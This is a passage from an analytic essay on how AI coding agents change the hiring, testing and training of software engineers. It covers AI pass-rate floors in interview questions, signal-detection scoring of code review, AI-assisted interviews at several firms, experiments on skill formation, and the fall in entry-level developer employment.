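| 0.50 | 33% | 3 |
| 0.90 | 5% | 19 |

At a floor of 0.5, an employer needs three questions to learn what she used to learn from one, and few interviews have time for that many. Questions lose more information about weak candidates. At this floor, a question keeps 47% of its information about someone with a 90% chance of doing the human part, but only 9% about someone with a 10% chance. A test with high floors may still identify the best candidates in a strong group, but it can hardly distinguish weak candidates from very weak ones.

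The equation also implies that nobody can do worse than the AI alone, but the engineer who spoiled more of her agent's work than she rescued did. Peh and colleagues concede that real candidates mix strategies and sometimes fail tasks they could do. An employer should want to know which candidates score below the AI alone, because they would make the agent's results worse.

Their test also deliberately requires no knowledge of the job, since the materials contain every fact the candidate needs. Any test for outsiders has to do something similar. But much of what an engineer adds to an agent's work comes from knowing the codebase and the customers, so a hiring test can at best show how well a candidate would use that knowledge once she had it.

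### Measuring the floor in advance

Testers need real candidates' answers to find out how often guessing works on a multiple-choice question. But they can estimate the AI floor, the pass rate from low-effort strategies such as copying the model's answer, before anyone sits the test. They do this by running those strategies on the same model the candidates will use. If copying passed a question 10% of the time, the chance of 29 failures in a row would be 0.9²⁹, or about 4.7%. So 29 runs without a pass show, with 95% confidence, that the floor for copying is below 10%. Five runs without a pass show only that it is below about 45%.

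The floor depends on the best of several low-effort strategies. Splitting the 5% risk of error among three strategies raises the requirement to 39 clean runs of each. Peh and colleagues don't yet meet this standard, because they screen each new question with five runs.

In late October 2026, Peh and colleagues made about 700 simulated runs on drafts of their questions. Many familiar ways of making a task hard did not stop the AI. It followed a rule written in the materials in 10 out of 10 runs and noticed two conflicting figures in 10 out of 10. When it had both a faulty draft and the source, it corrected every error. Judged on the quality of the work alone, a candidate who simply pasted the task into the AI fell short on ten of the 16 questions. Only three of those ten held up in every condition against the best low-effort strategy the team could construct.

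Questions were more robust when new information arrived during the task, or when passing required an action that someone copying the AI's answer would never take, such as stopping an automated process. Questions that relied on a bad habit of the AI, such as leaving in a fault that a careful person would remove, were fragile. On one of these, the AI made its usual mistake in 9 out of 10 runs. Peh and colleagues then added six facts to the materials that didn't affect the human part of the task, and the rate fell to 4 in 10.

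A new model can change all of these habits, so Peh and colleagues treat a change of model as a new test and would measure every floor again. For 26 questions, with three strategies per question and 39 runs per strategy, someone would have to mark more than 3,000 runs.

They also graded 155 runs by simulated copiers under the test's marking rules. One reached the passing standard, and another 85 reached the basic level below it. This is a good sign, but the copiers used only the plainest strategy, the design team had revised its questions against the same model, and an AI assistant did the marking. Copiers would also fail if the questions were impossible, but the simulated careful candidate passed five of the six questions it sat. No human candidates took part in any of these experiments, and Peh and colleagues acknowledge they have yet to show that scores reflect how people work with AI in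 a real job.

### Review as detection

A code review test can go wrong in a second way, even with the AI switched off. Suppose a candidate reviews 100 changes, 20 of them faulty, and flags 14 of the faulty changes and 8 of the 80 sound ones. Her hit rate is 14/20, or 0.70, and her false-alarm rate is 8/80, or 0.10.

Signal detection theory, which Peh and colleagues use for this kind of task, combines the two rates into one measure of sensitivity:

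d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate).

Here z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the mean. For this candidate, d′ = 0.52 − (−1.28), or about 1.8. If every change made her suspicious to some degree, her suspicion would average 1.8 standard deviations higher for faulty changes than for sound ones. A reviewer who can't tell them apart has a d′ of zero.

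| Candidate | Faulty changes flagged, of 20 | Sound changes flagged, of 80 | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one above | 14 | 8 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 1.8 |
| Flags 90 changes at random | 18 | 72 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Flags only when nearly sure | 8 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.025 | 1.7 |

An interviewer who counts only the bugs found would hire the candidate who flags at random, and who would then send back 72 of every 100 sound changes on the job. Peh and colleagues therefore place true but surprising statements next to the errors, and a candidate passes only by catching the errors and leaving the true statements alone. In a code review test, the equivalent of a true but surprising statement is a correct change that looks odd.

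The candidate who flags only when nearly sure separates good changes from bad almost as well as the first candidate, but she sets a higher threshold for objecting. The right threshold depends on the stakes. If a false alarm wastes $60 of an author's time and a missed fault costs $20,000, she should flag any change with more than a 0.3% chance of being faulty. If a missed fault costs only $100, the threshold is 38%. Candidates need to know what a mistake would cost for the test to be fair. Otherwise, a cautious person will lose marks for guessing the stakes wrongly.

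Few interviews are long enough for a candidate to review 100 changes. Finding 14 of 20 faults is consistent with a true hit rate from about 48% to 85%. Finding two of three planted bugs is consistent with a rate from about 20% to 94%, so an interviewer can learn almost nothing about the candidate from that result alone.

When candidates may use AI, they can score at least as well as the AI does alone. In Peh and colleagues' simulations, the AI caught every error when it had the source to compare against. A company could test candidates with planted defects that its automated reviewers have already missed. The AI alone would then score close to zero until a newer model can find those defects.

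### Interviews with an assistant

Employers have started using such tests without waiting for the research, but not all of them allow AI. In a survey by CoderPad, which sells interview software, 34% of hiring leaders did not allow it in interviews and assessments (cited in Demir, 2026, *Coding Interviews Should Evaluate AI Collaboration*).

Canva, the design software company, now expects candidates to use AI in its interviews. In *Yes, You Can Use AI in Our Interviews*, Newton reports that AI tools solved the company's old questions correctly in seconds, often from a single prompt. Candidates now get a vaguer problem, such as building a control system for takeoffs and landings at a busy airport. Interviewers look at whether they ask about the requirements and whether they can find and fix faults in the AI's code, which is close to the reviewing part of the job. Newton says that the interviews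 give "strong predictive signals" about performance but offers no figures. He also reports that people who could code but had little experience of AI often struggled. The interviews may therefore be rewarding practice with particular tools, which a good engineer could pick up in her first month.

Google planned a similar pilot for the second half of 2026. Candidates would use an AI assistant to find bugs in an existing codebase and improve its performance, according to Entrepreneur's *Google Is Testing a New Rule That Could Transform Job Interviews*, which draws on an internal document. Interviewers would grade how candidates prompt the AI, check its output and debug.

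Meta's version is the best described, although most of the detail comes from companies that coach candidates. 404 Media's *Meta Is Going to Let Job Candidates Use AI During Coding Tests* first reported the plan from internal messages, and Meta began using the format in October 2025. King pieced together how it works from candidates' accounts in *Meta's AI-Enabled Coding Interview*. Candidates get 60 minutes to work on an unfamiliar project of several files. They find and fix a bug, build a feature that needs at least 120 lines of code, and then make it handle much larger inputs. The AI assistant can read the files but can't edit them. Interviewers judge problem solving, code quality, verification and communication, as they do in Meta's older coding interview, which candidates still take without AI.

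The format measures how well a candidate reads unfamiliar code and explains what she accepts from the AI. An interviewer can see both, and someone who only copies the AI's answers would find them hard to fake. But the format controls the AI floor badly, because candidates choose among several models of very different strength, so two people may face the same question with different floors. One candidate's assistant pointed out the bug without being asked. Others found theirs much less helpful than in the practice session, and King thinks Meta instructs the AI to hold back. That would lower the floor, but it would also test people on a worse AI than the one they would use at work. Peh and colleagues give everybody the same model and let it behave normally.

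King also reports that the pool has only about nine problems, which candidates share with one another. Wahome reports in *Using AI in Meta's AI-assisted coding interview* that Meta tells candidates in its preparation material that using AI is optional and does not affect the result, but a source inside Meta told King that candidates should use it. Neither King nor Wahome cites any evidence on whether people who do well in this interview do well in the job. Peh and colleagues looked for a published validation of commercial coding tests that allow AI and found none.

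### A take-home test that Claude kept passing

Anthropic's *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* (Hume, January 2026) is the most detailed published account of what happens to a good test as models improve. It describes a test Hume designed to hire performance engineers, who make programs run faster on specialized chips. Candidates had four hours to speed up a slow program for a simulated chip, and were scored on how many clock cycles the program still needed. They could use AI, as they would at work. About 1,000 people took the test over a year and a half.

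By May 2025, more than half of the candidates would have scored better by handing the whole task to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, even though they were free to use AI themselves. Claude Opus 4 then beat almost every candidate's four-hour result. Hume found the point where Opus 4 began to struggle, started the second version of the test there, and cut the time to two hours. That version lasted several months.

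Claude Opus 4.5 reached the passing score on the test in under an hour. It then stopped because it concluded, as most people did, that the chip's memory made further progress impossible. When Hume told it what score was achievable, it found a way around the limit, and after two hours it matched the best result any human had reached in that time. A candidate could not have given it this hint, because they could not have known the achievable score.

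Some colleagues suggested banning AI. Hume refused, partly because a ban is hard to enforce and partly because he thought people who are still useful at work should be able to show it in a test. Others suggested passing only candidates who did substantially better than Claude alone, which would directly test what the candidate adds. Hume objected that people spend about half of the two hours understanding the problem, and by then Claude is so far ahead that their best strategy may be to watch it work.

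This is a serious problem for measuring value added in an interview. The same engineer might add nothing in two hours but a great deal over a month of debugging and design. Hume wrote that people still beat the models when they had unlimited time, and the fastest human solution was well ahead of anything Claude had produced. Models have improved a lot since then, but the length of the test would still matter.

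Hume next tried a problem based on one of the hardest things he had done at work. Opus 4.5 solved it, probably because engineers have written a lot about that kind of problem. He finally chose puzzles in a tiny programming language unlike anything used in ordinary work. He provided no debugging tools, so that candidates had to decide whether to build some. Opus 4.5 failed the puzzle he tried it on. The test now measures reasoning under unfamiliar rules, and Hume regrets that it no longer resembles the job.

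His evidence that the tests work is encouraging but limited. The top scorer in an early group soon found a way around a serious fault that was blocking a launch, and the team hired several of its best engineers straight from university because of their scores. He says scores on the puzzles "correlate well" with the quality of candidates' past work, but he gives no number. An employer never learns how the people it rejected would have done, so examples of successful hires can't show how many good engineers the test turned away.

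A company could learn more by giving a new test to its current engineers, whose work it already knows, and comparing their scores with ratings from people who have not seen the scores. Hume did this with one capable colleague, who beat every candidate, but a real check would involve thirty or forty engineers. The test should also contain several separate tasks. Peh and colleagues cite long-standing research showing that performance on one task only weakly predicts performance on another, which counts against interviews built around a single long problem. Hume thinks his puzzles may be more reliable than the original test for the same reason.

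Another Anthropic manager, Felix Rieseberg, dropped the coding round for his team in October 2026 because Claude did better at it than most candidates. He had not chosen a replacement, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic manager drops coding interviews after realizing Claude is better at them* (2026). For now, he looks through résumés and portfolios for small prototypes that show taste and careful thinking.

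### Code as a signal of ability

Portfolios have the same weakness as take-home tests. Programmers have long published code partly to show employers what they can do, and economists call such evidence a signal. The signal is useful only if unskilled people find it harder to produce good code. Suppose half of all applicants are skilled, and 90% of the skilled and 10% of the unskilled could produce an impressive project by hand. An employer who sees one can be 90% sure that its author is skilled. If AI raises those shares to 95% and 70% without changing anyone's skill, she can be only 58% sure.

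Ye (2025), in *Task Efficiency and Signaling in the Age of GenAI*, looked for this effect among developers who contributed to the open-source projects of US public companies. GitHub Copilot, launched in June 2022, helped more with programming languages in which its model had seen more code. Ye compared the quarter of developers whose languages gained most to the other developers, before and after the launch.

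Senior developers responded by coding more, and their activity rose about 9% more than juniors' did, although other studies find that juniors gain most from AI. Juniors instead put their effort into new projects, which Ye found to be more original than those led by seniors. Among juniors who changed companies, the more innovative ones tended to be promoted, while those who mainly wrote code tended to move down. Ye found no such pattern in moves within a company, where managers already know their employees' ability. This difference is what one would expect if outside employers had stopped trusting code as evidence of ability.

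The interpretation is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because Ye observed what developers did, not how employers judged them. Employers may instead need fewer people who only write code. For a direct test, Ye cites an experiment by Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright (2024), in which AI made evaluators about 4 to 9% worse at identifying real expertise, though the participants wrote pitches rather than programs.

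Both results come from much weaker tools than today's. In 2022, original projects were still hard to fake. Agents can now build a working prototype from a short description. The creative projects that helped Ye's juniors stand out and the prototypes that Rieseberg looks for are therefore probably losing value as signals too. An employer can recover some of that value by asking the candidate why she built the project that way. McKelvey Connect's *Tips for Using AI Tools in Technical Interviews* (2026) quotes an interviewer at a company that allowed unlimited AI, who said that about 20% of candidates could not explain how their own working solutions worked.

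### Keeping some tests free of AI

The simplest way to remove the AI floor is to have candidates answer questions in a room without an assistant. The floor is then near zero and new models can't raise it, so an employer can use the same questions for years and compare this year's candidates with last year's.

Jane Street, a trading firm where most engineers now use AI every day, still runs most of its interview rounds without it. *Our software engineering interviews are changing (a little)* (November 2026) says the firm wants people with good instincts for building software and doesn't think it needs AI to find them. The firm also doesn't want to penalize applicants with little practice using agents, the group that struggled at Canva. Since the summer it has been testing a few rounds for student applicants on software design, checking code and using AI. It has kept the details vague because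 they are still changing, and it has published no results.

Some of the employers interviewed for *Four Years of GenAI* (2026) ban AI in hiring tests because they want to see baseline skills, which they think people need to build good software with AI. The evidence for that belief is mixed. By the better of Riedl and Weidmann's estimates, a good test without AI would account for about 40% of the differences in how well people work with it. Such a test is therefore useful, but only as one part of a hiring process.

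Interview rounds with and without AI misjudge candidates in different ways, which is a good reason to use both, as Meta does. The AI-free round could also test more than writing algorithms from memory. Candidates could be told what is at stake and asked to review printed code changes, some faulty and some merely odd. They could also answer questions about work they had just done with AI, which tests whether they understand any of it without the assistant.

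A ban works only if the employer can enforce it. Suppose an honest candidate could pass 60% of the questions on a remote test and a dishonest one could pass 30% unaided, but the dishonest candidate uses an AI that passes 90%. By the formula for the AI floor, the dishonest candidate would pass 93%. A floor that applies only to dishonest candidates is worse than one that applies to everybody, because it gives the dishonest an advantage. Software that watches candidates at home is not an easy answer, since *Yesterday's Interviews for Today's Engineers* (2026) warns that covert surveillance creates new problems of validity and fairness.

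Many employers have gone back to testing candidates in person or under supervision. In an October 2026 survey of 1,500 employers by the job site ZipRecruiter, reported by TechSpot, 62.5% of those in the information sector required a formal skills test, and around 70% had moved such tests to supervised or in-person sessions. These sessions take staff time and travel. Hume originally chose a take-home test because he had more promising applicants than his team had time to interview.

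## Teaching and hiring beginners

Supervised tests can pick out applicants who already know how to judge code, but beginners still have to learn how. Beckett (2026), in *The LLM Gap in Staff+ Interviews*, worries that they are losing the chance. Engineers used to develop judgment by writing a lot of code and breaking things. AI now writes much of that code, so employers ask junior engineers to judge it instead. Beckett says nobody can do this well without having written and debugged enough code to know what good code looks like.

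If he is right, a company that automates its beginners' work also cuts off its supply of future reviewers. That conclusion depends on several claims, any of which could be false. It assumes that people learn to judge code mainly by writing and fixing it, that using AI interferes with that learning, and that other kinds of practice, such as reading code, work much less well. It also assumes that beginners are getting less practice, and that teams will still need human reviewers by the time today's beginners would have become good ones.

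### Effects with and effects of

In 1991 the education researchers Gavriel Salomon, David Perkins and Tamar Globerson distinguished effects "with" a technology, the gains a person makes while using it, from effects "of" a technology, the changes in the person's own abilities that remain after they stop using it.

Suppose two junior engineers each finish ten fixes a week with an agent, but in a week without it, one finishes six and the other two. Their output with the agent was the same, but using it may have affected their skills very differently. Uplift and value added over AI both measure results achieved with AI, so neither shows whether an engineer is learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that companies' usage records have the same limitation. These records cover huge numbers of people but show only how they use the skills they already have, while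 experiments can measure learning but only on a small scale. The paper does not claim that AI is eroding learning across the population.

Reviewers need to understand code without the AI's help, even if they always have it at work. They add value where the AI has gone wrong, and asking the same AI is then less likely to help. Peh and colleagues test candidates' understanding with the AI switched off because work done with it may reflect the AI's ability rather than the candidate's.

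### Learning a new library

The best-known experiment on programmers comes from Anthropic's fellowship program. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. More than half had at least seven years' experience. Half of the participants, chosen at random, could use a chat assistant running GPT-4o, which could see their code and write a complete solution. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, including writing a timer that prints every second while other functions run, and then took a 14-question quiz without AI.

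The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 than the group without AI. If scores followed a bell curve, the average person without AI did better than about 77% of the people with it. The AI group wasn't detectably faster, although all of them finished both tasks and four of the 26 people without AI did not. People with AI scored lower at every level of experience. The gap was widest on debugging questions and narrowest on questions about reading code. Shen and Tamkin think the people without AI did better because they ran into more errors and had to fix them themselves.

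They also watched recordings of how people used the assistant, and sorted 24 of them into six groups.

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
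| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The 12 people in the first three groups averaged 33%, and the other 12 averaged 69%. People without AI averaged 67%, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. This suggests that handing the thinking to AI lowered the scores, and that people can use AI without losing much. But the participants chose how to use it, so the 12 who scored higher may have been more curious or more able to begin with. The groups are also tiny.

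The experiment supports the claim that AI can interfere with learning, at least for people who delegate and in the first hour. It can't show whether the AI group would have caught up after a month of using Trio. The participants also didn't use a modern agent, and Shen and Tamkin expect agents to do more harm because people spend less time working out what to ask.

### Whether reviewing can replace writing

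Balepur and colleagues' trial compared a coding agent with a limited chatbot, and it tested something closer to a reviewer's job. Students were asked to build a web version of tic-tac-toe in which each player places two symbols per turn. Those with the agent mostly wrote prompts and accepted or rejected changes, while the others had to write the code themselves.

Afterwards, every student answered up to 12 questions about their own code, such as which functions it contained and what would happen if a line changed. The agent group scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower. Everyone then had 20 minutes to add features, such as a reset button, without the agent. The agent group did only slightly better, even though they started with better code. After Balepur and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the first version, the agent group did worse.

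Careful reviewing seemed to help. The seven students who accepted an agent's changes file by file answered 78% of the questions correctly, compared with 62% for the six who accepted changes automatically. But the careful reviewers knew more beforehand, and even they understood their code less well than the average student who had written it. One student rarely reviewed anything despite expecting this to be "detrimental in the long run".

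Among students who had the agent, those who knew more web programming at the start did no better than the others on the first task, but they understood their code better. A teacher or employer who judges only the finished program would miss that difference.

These results favour Beckett's view, but they measure how well people understand a library or a program they have just worked on. Neither experiment tested his claim directly, which would require teaching one group by writing code and another by reviewing it for the same number of hours, then having both look for defects in unfamiliar code. The claim is also more plausible for some faults than others. Writing and debugging code probably teaches people to notice a wrong condition or a missing corner case, but they learn that real images load slowly in the reading pane, or how a shop's discounts should work, by working with the product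 and its customers.

### Beyond the first hour

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming contest website, from 2018 to 2025, and uses a pattern in their practice records as a sign of possible AI use. Users who showed this pattern more strongly improved more slowly, except those on teams for the two leading student contests, which ban AI. Among contestants who reached the university competition after AI became common, those who had shifted further towards the pattern did better without AI. The paper suggests that contests without AI select people who use it to support their practice rather than to avoid practising. However, some users may have turned to AI because they had already stopped improving.

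In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles without help, then with simulated AI help on request, then without it again. Making help cheaper led people to ask for it more often, and those who asked did worse once it was gone. The first stage measured each person's earlier ability, but logic puzzles are very different from software work.

*Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) reports interviews with 13 junior developers. Twelve said they no longer ask senior colleagues how to implement something or which library to use. They still ask about business rules, project conventions and architecture, where a colleague can add most to an AI's answers. These conversations matter more now that developers find less mentoring in code review. Most of those interviewed thought they learned less deeply with AI than by reading and by trial and error. Some had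 set themselves rules, such as "I don't use any function I haven't understood the reason for".

The wider evidence on AI and learning is thin. A Stanford review in November 2026 found only 52 studies that could test cause and effect among 1,686 papers, as Education Week reported in *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning? The Answer Isn't So Simple*. Students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, which fits the Trio experiment, but neither use helped consistently. That inconsistency is a reason not to base a curriculum on the Trio experiment alone, which studied 52 programmers.

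### What teachers could change

Many proposals would have students write less code and judge more of it. *The Rise of AI-Native Software Engineering* (Alenezi, 2026) reviews 48 studies and recommends a four-phase curriculum that includes writing specifications and critical evaluation. Such a review can show what researchers think graduates need, but not whether a course that teaches it works.

The simplest change is to have students read and review more code. Some evidence for this comes from students who checked an agent's work file by file, but it is weak because they chose to do so. It also suggests that students should read code in addition to writing it.

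Teachers could also give students programs with planted bugs, so that every student meets some errors. In the Trio experiment, the gap between programmers with and without AI was widest in debugging, apparently because those without it had met more errors. As in a hiring test, some of the programs should be correct but odd-looking. The programmers in the experiment were fixing their own mistakes while trying to get something working, but searching for someone else's may teach less, and Shen and Tamkin did not test that kind of practice.

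A third proposal is to have students explain their code aloud. Lehtinen, Lukkarinen and Haaranen (2021), in *Students Struggle to Explain Their Own Program Code*, asked students in an online beginners' course about small programs they had just submitted. About a third struggled to answer. Even before ChatGPT, then, a working program was not good proof of understanding, and AI makes it much easier to submit one without any. Explaining code correctly was also more closely linked to doing well and staying on the course than submitting a correct program was. Shen and Tamkin cite work by Kannam and colleagues (2025), who found that interviewing students about their code helped them learn. This proposal has better evidence than planted bugs or specifications, but interviewing 300 students for fifteen minutes each takes 75 hours per assignment.

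Beckett suggests a workplace version, in which a junior engineer explains why a design is good or bad before reading the AI's assessment. Otherwise, the engineer may just repeat it.

To write a specification, students have to say exactly what a program should do, as engineers do when they instruct an agent. In Balepur and colleagues' study, students who turned the task's requirements into technical instructions understood their code better (74%) than those who pasted the requirements in (65%), although both groups knew about the same amount beforehand. Only nine students ever wrote such instructions, and working out the technical terms may have required some understanding of the code.

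AI-free stages have the most direct support, because the Trio experiment compared people working with and without AI. But teachers can't rely on telling students not to use it. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the group told not to use AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did after stricter warnings. The researchers eventually checked screen recordings. Supervised sessions would solve this, as they do in hiring.

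Teachers could also change the AI. *AI Cosmos* (2026) describes a system designed for teaching. In a study using bar-exam material, the system produced immediate learning gains 0.56 standard deviations larger than an ordinary assistant did (interval 0.10 to 1.05). Its advantage over a language model acting as a teacher was 0.34 standard deviations and could have been zero, so much of the benefit may come simply from telling a model to teach.

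### Jobs for young developers

Changes in teaching will not help much if graduates can't find a first job. The most detailed evidence on this comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which used the payroll company ADP's records on 3.5 to 5 million US workers a month. It divided occupations into five groups by how much of their work AI could do. Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the most exposed groups was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others. A year earlier, the gap was 15%. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. The gap among young workers opened because firms hired fewer of them, not because more of them left.

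Software developers are in the group of workers most exposed to AI. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* shows large declines in employment for the youngest developers, modest declines for those slightly older, and growth for the rest. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) reports a 20% fall for young developers, while software job listings overall rose 15%, led by senior and AI-related jobs. Lichtenberg's *Young workers were sold AI as a shortcut* (2026), citing the Burning Glass Institute and Girls Who Code, reports that listings for beginners fell 27% in four years while senior developers' pay jumped.

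It is harder to say how much of this is due to AI. Interest rates began rising in March 2022, months before ChatGPT, and expensive borrowing discourages hiring. Technology firms had also hired heavily during the pandemic and may simply have stopped. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI with the fifth least exposed, adjusting for several such factors.

| What the comparison adjusts for | Change in employment at ages 22–25, most exposed fifth relative to least exposed |
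|---|---|
| Nothing | −18 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 points |
| Remote work | −15 points |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −9 points |
| All three | −8 points, not clearly different from zero |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap, partly because AI can do little of the work in jobs such as construction, which are the most sensitive to rates. Adjusting for college education halves the gap, but it may also remove part of AI's own effect, because AI is good at the written, standardized knowledge that colleges teach.

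The gap hardly changes when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out computer occupations or technology firms, so technology's hiring boom cannot explain what happened in other occupations, though it may explain part of what happened to programmers. Young workers in the most exposed occupations gained about 13 points on the least exposed up to mid-2020 and have since lost about 30, which leaves them about 17 points below where they were before the pandemic. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), the same researchers wrote that the fall for young developers has several causes. They also found that, after adjusting for changes affecting whole firms, the decline among exposed young workers became significant only in 2024.

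Other data show smaller effects. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was about 2 points in a national survey and 13 in the payroll records, which cover mostly larger firms. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in summer 2026, compared with earlier summers or with other workers. Both findings can be true, since a computing graduate who takes a job in a shop is employed but isn't learning to review code there.

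Students seem to be responding to the job market. Undergraduate enrolment in US computer and information science fell by more than 12% in autumn 2026, according to National Student Clearinghouse data reported in Business Standard's *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs*. Enrolment in all subjects rose slightly. Over two years, computing programs lost 18% of their undergraduates and 27% of their graduate students, so undergraduate numbers must have fallen by about 7% in 2025. These totals cover every year of study, so either many existing students gave up their computing degrees or the number of new students fell by much more than 12%. Students who start in 2026 will look for jobs around 2030, so they have to guess what a very different market will be like.

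Beginners are therefore getting less practice at work, whatever the cause, and fewer of them are starting degrees that would prepare them for it.

### Newcomers who do not second-guess the model

Some employers think experience has become a drawback. *Why I Now Prefer Interns Over Senior Developers* (2026), by a data science teacher, describes Varun, a student intern who records calls with a client, gives the transcript to a coding agent, shows the client the result and repeats the process. He was told not to try to understand what the client said. According to his employer, he is three times as fast as people with five years' experience, who second-guess the model and rewrite its output.

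This is one employer's account of one intern, with no data on quality, but the idea is coherent. Suppose an agent gets 70 of 100 tasks right, and a veteran who corrects some of its mistakes but spoils some of its good work raises that to 77. If an intern passes on the agent's work unchanged for 300 tasks in the same time, 210 are right.

| | Tasks done | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veteran | 100 | 77 | 23 |
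| Intern | 300 | 210 | 90 |

The intern delivers 133 more correct results and 67 more wrong ones. He is worth more to the firm if the client has 300 things worth doing and a wrong result costs less than about twice what a correct one earns. These conditions may well hold for prototypes that a client inspects at once, but they clearly do not hold for payments. The same employer makes an exception for banking, pharmaceuticals and other regulated work, where he wants experts to catch the AI's mistakes.

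Varun's client judges each result and asks for changes. Varun only carries messages to and from the agent, which makes him cheap to hire but also easy to replace. The essay mentions Usha Rengaraju, a research leader who used to employ six or seven interns and has replaced them with AI. It also says that its author would hire anyone who could deliver useful work in four hours with an agent and explain what the agent got wrong. Varun's instructions give him little practice at explaining the agent's mistakes.

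### Why a firm might not train its future reviewers

A firm that expects to need experienced reviewers in five years may still decide not to train any. Once an engineer knows how to review code, other firms will pay for that skill, and her employer must match their offers or lose her. The firm that paid for her training therefore keeps little of the benefit. It would be cheaper to hire engineers whom other firms have trained, but if every firm does this, there will be no trained engineers to hire.

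Firms used to train beginners partly because beginners did useful work while they learned. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI may be automating the routine, easily checked tasks that used to justify hiring beginners.

Suppose a beginner costs $130,000 a year, including the time senior colleagues spend teaching her, and needs two years of training. Afterwards she is worth $200,000 a year to the firm because she knows its code, while other firms would pay her $185,000. If her employer matches that salary and she stays four years, the firm gains $15,000 in each of those years.

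| | Before AI | With AI doing much of the routine work |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of employing and teaching her for two years | $260,000 | $260,000 |
| Value of her work in those years | $220,000 | $120,000 |
| What the firm keeps over the next four years | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Firm's gain or loss from training her | $20,000 | −$80,000 |

The value of her work falls in the second column because it counts only what she adds to the AI.

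Training her would still be worthwhile overall. If she would otherwise earn $100,000, training raises her pay by $85,000 a year, which covers the firm's loss in the first year. She could pay for it herself by accepting $40,000 a year less while she learns, but many graduates can't afford that, and she can't easily check beforehand whether the firm will teach her. A contract that makes her repay some of the cost if she leaves early would protect the firm but could trap her in a bad job. Several firms, or a government, could share the cost.

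The jump in senior pay gives beginners a stronger reason to seek training, but it also raises what the firm must pay to keep them once they are trained, so it does not solve the problem. The firm gains more from teaching knowledge that is useful only there. If only two engineers understand its payment system, it has good reason to teach a third, because she can't use most of that knowledge elsewhere.

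Firms also have to guess how good AI reviewers will be by the time a beginner is ready. If AI reviewers improve so much that she adds only $150,000 a year to what they do, and other firms offer more than that for her other skills, her employer will have no reason to match the offer and will lose the whole $140,000 it spent on her. If a firm trains nobody and AI reviewers improve less than it expected, it will have to compete for the few experienced reviewers left and pay whatever they ask.
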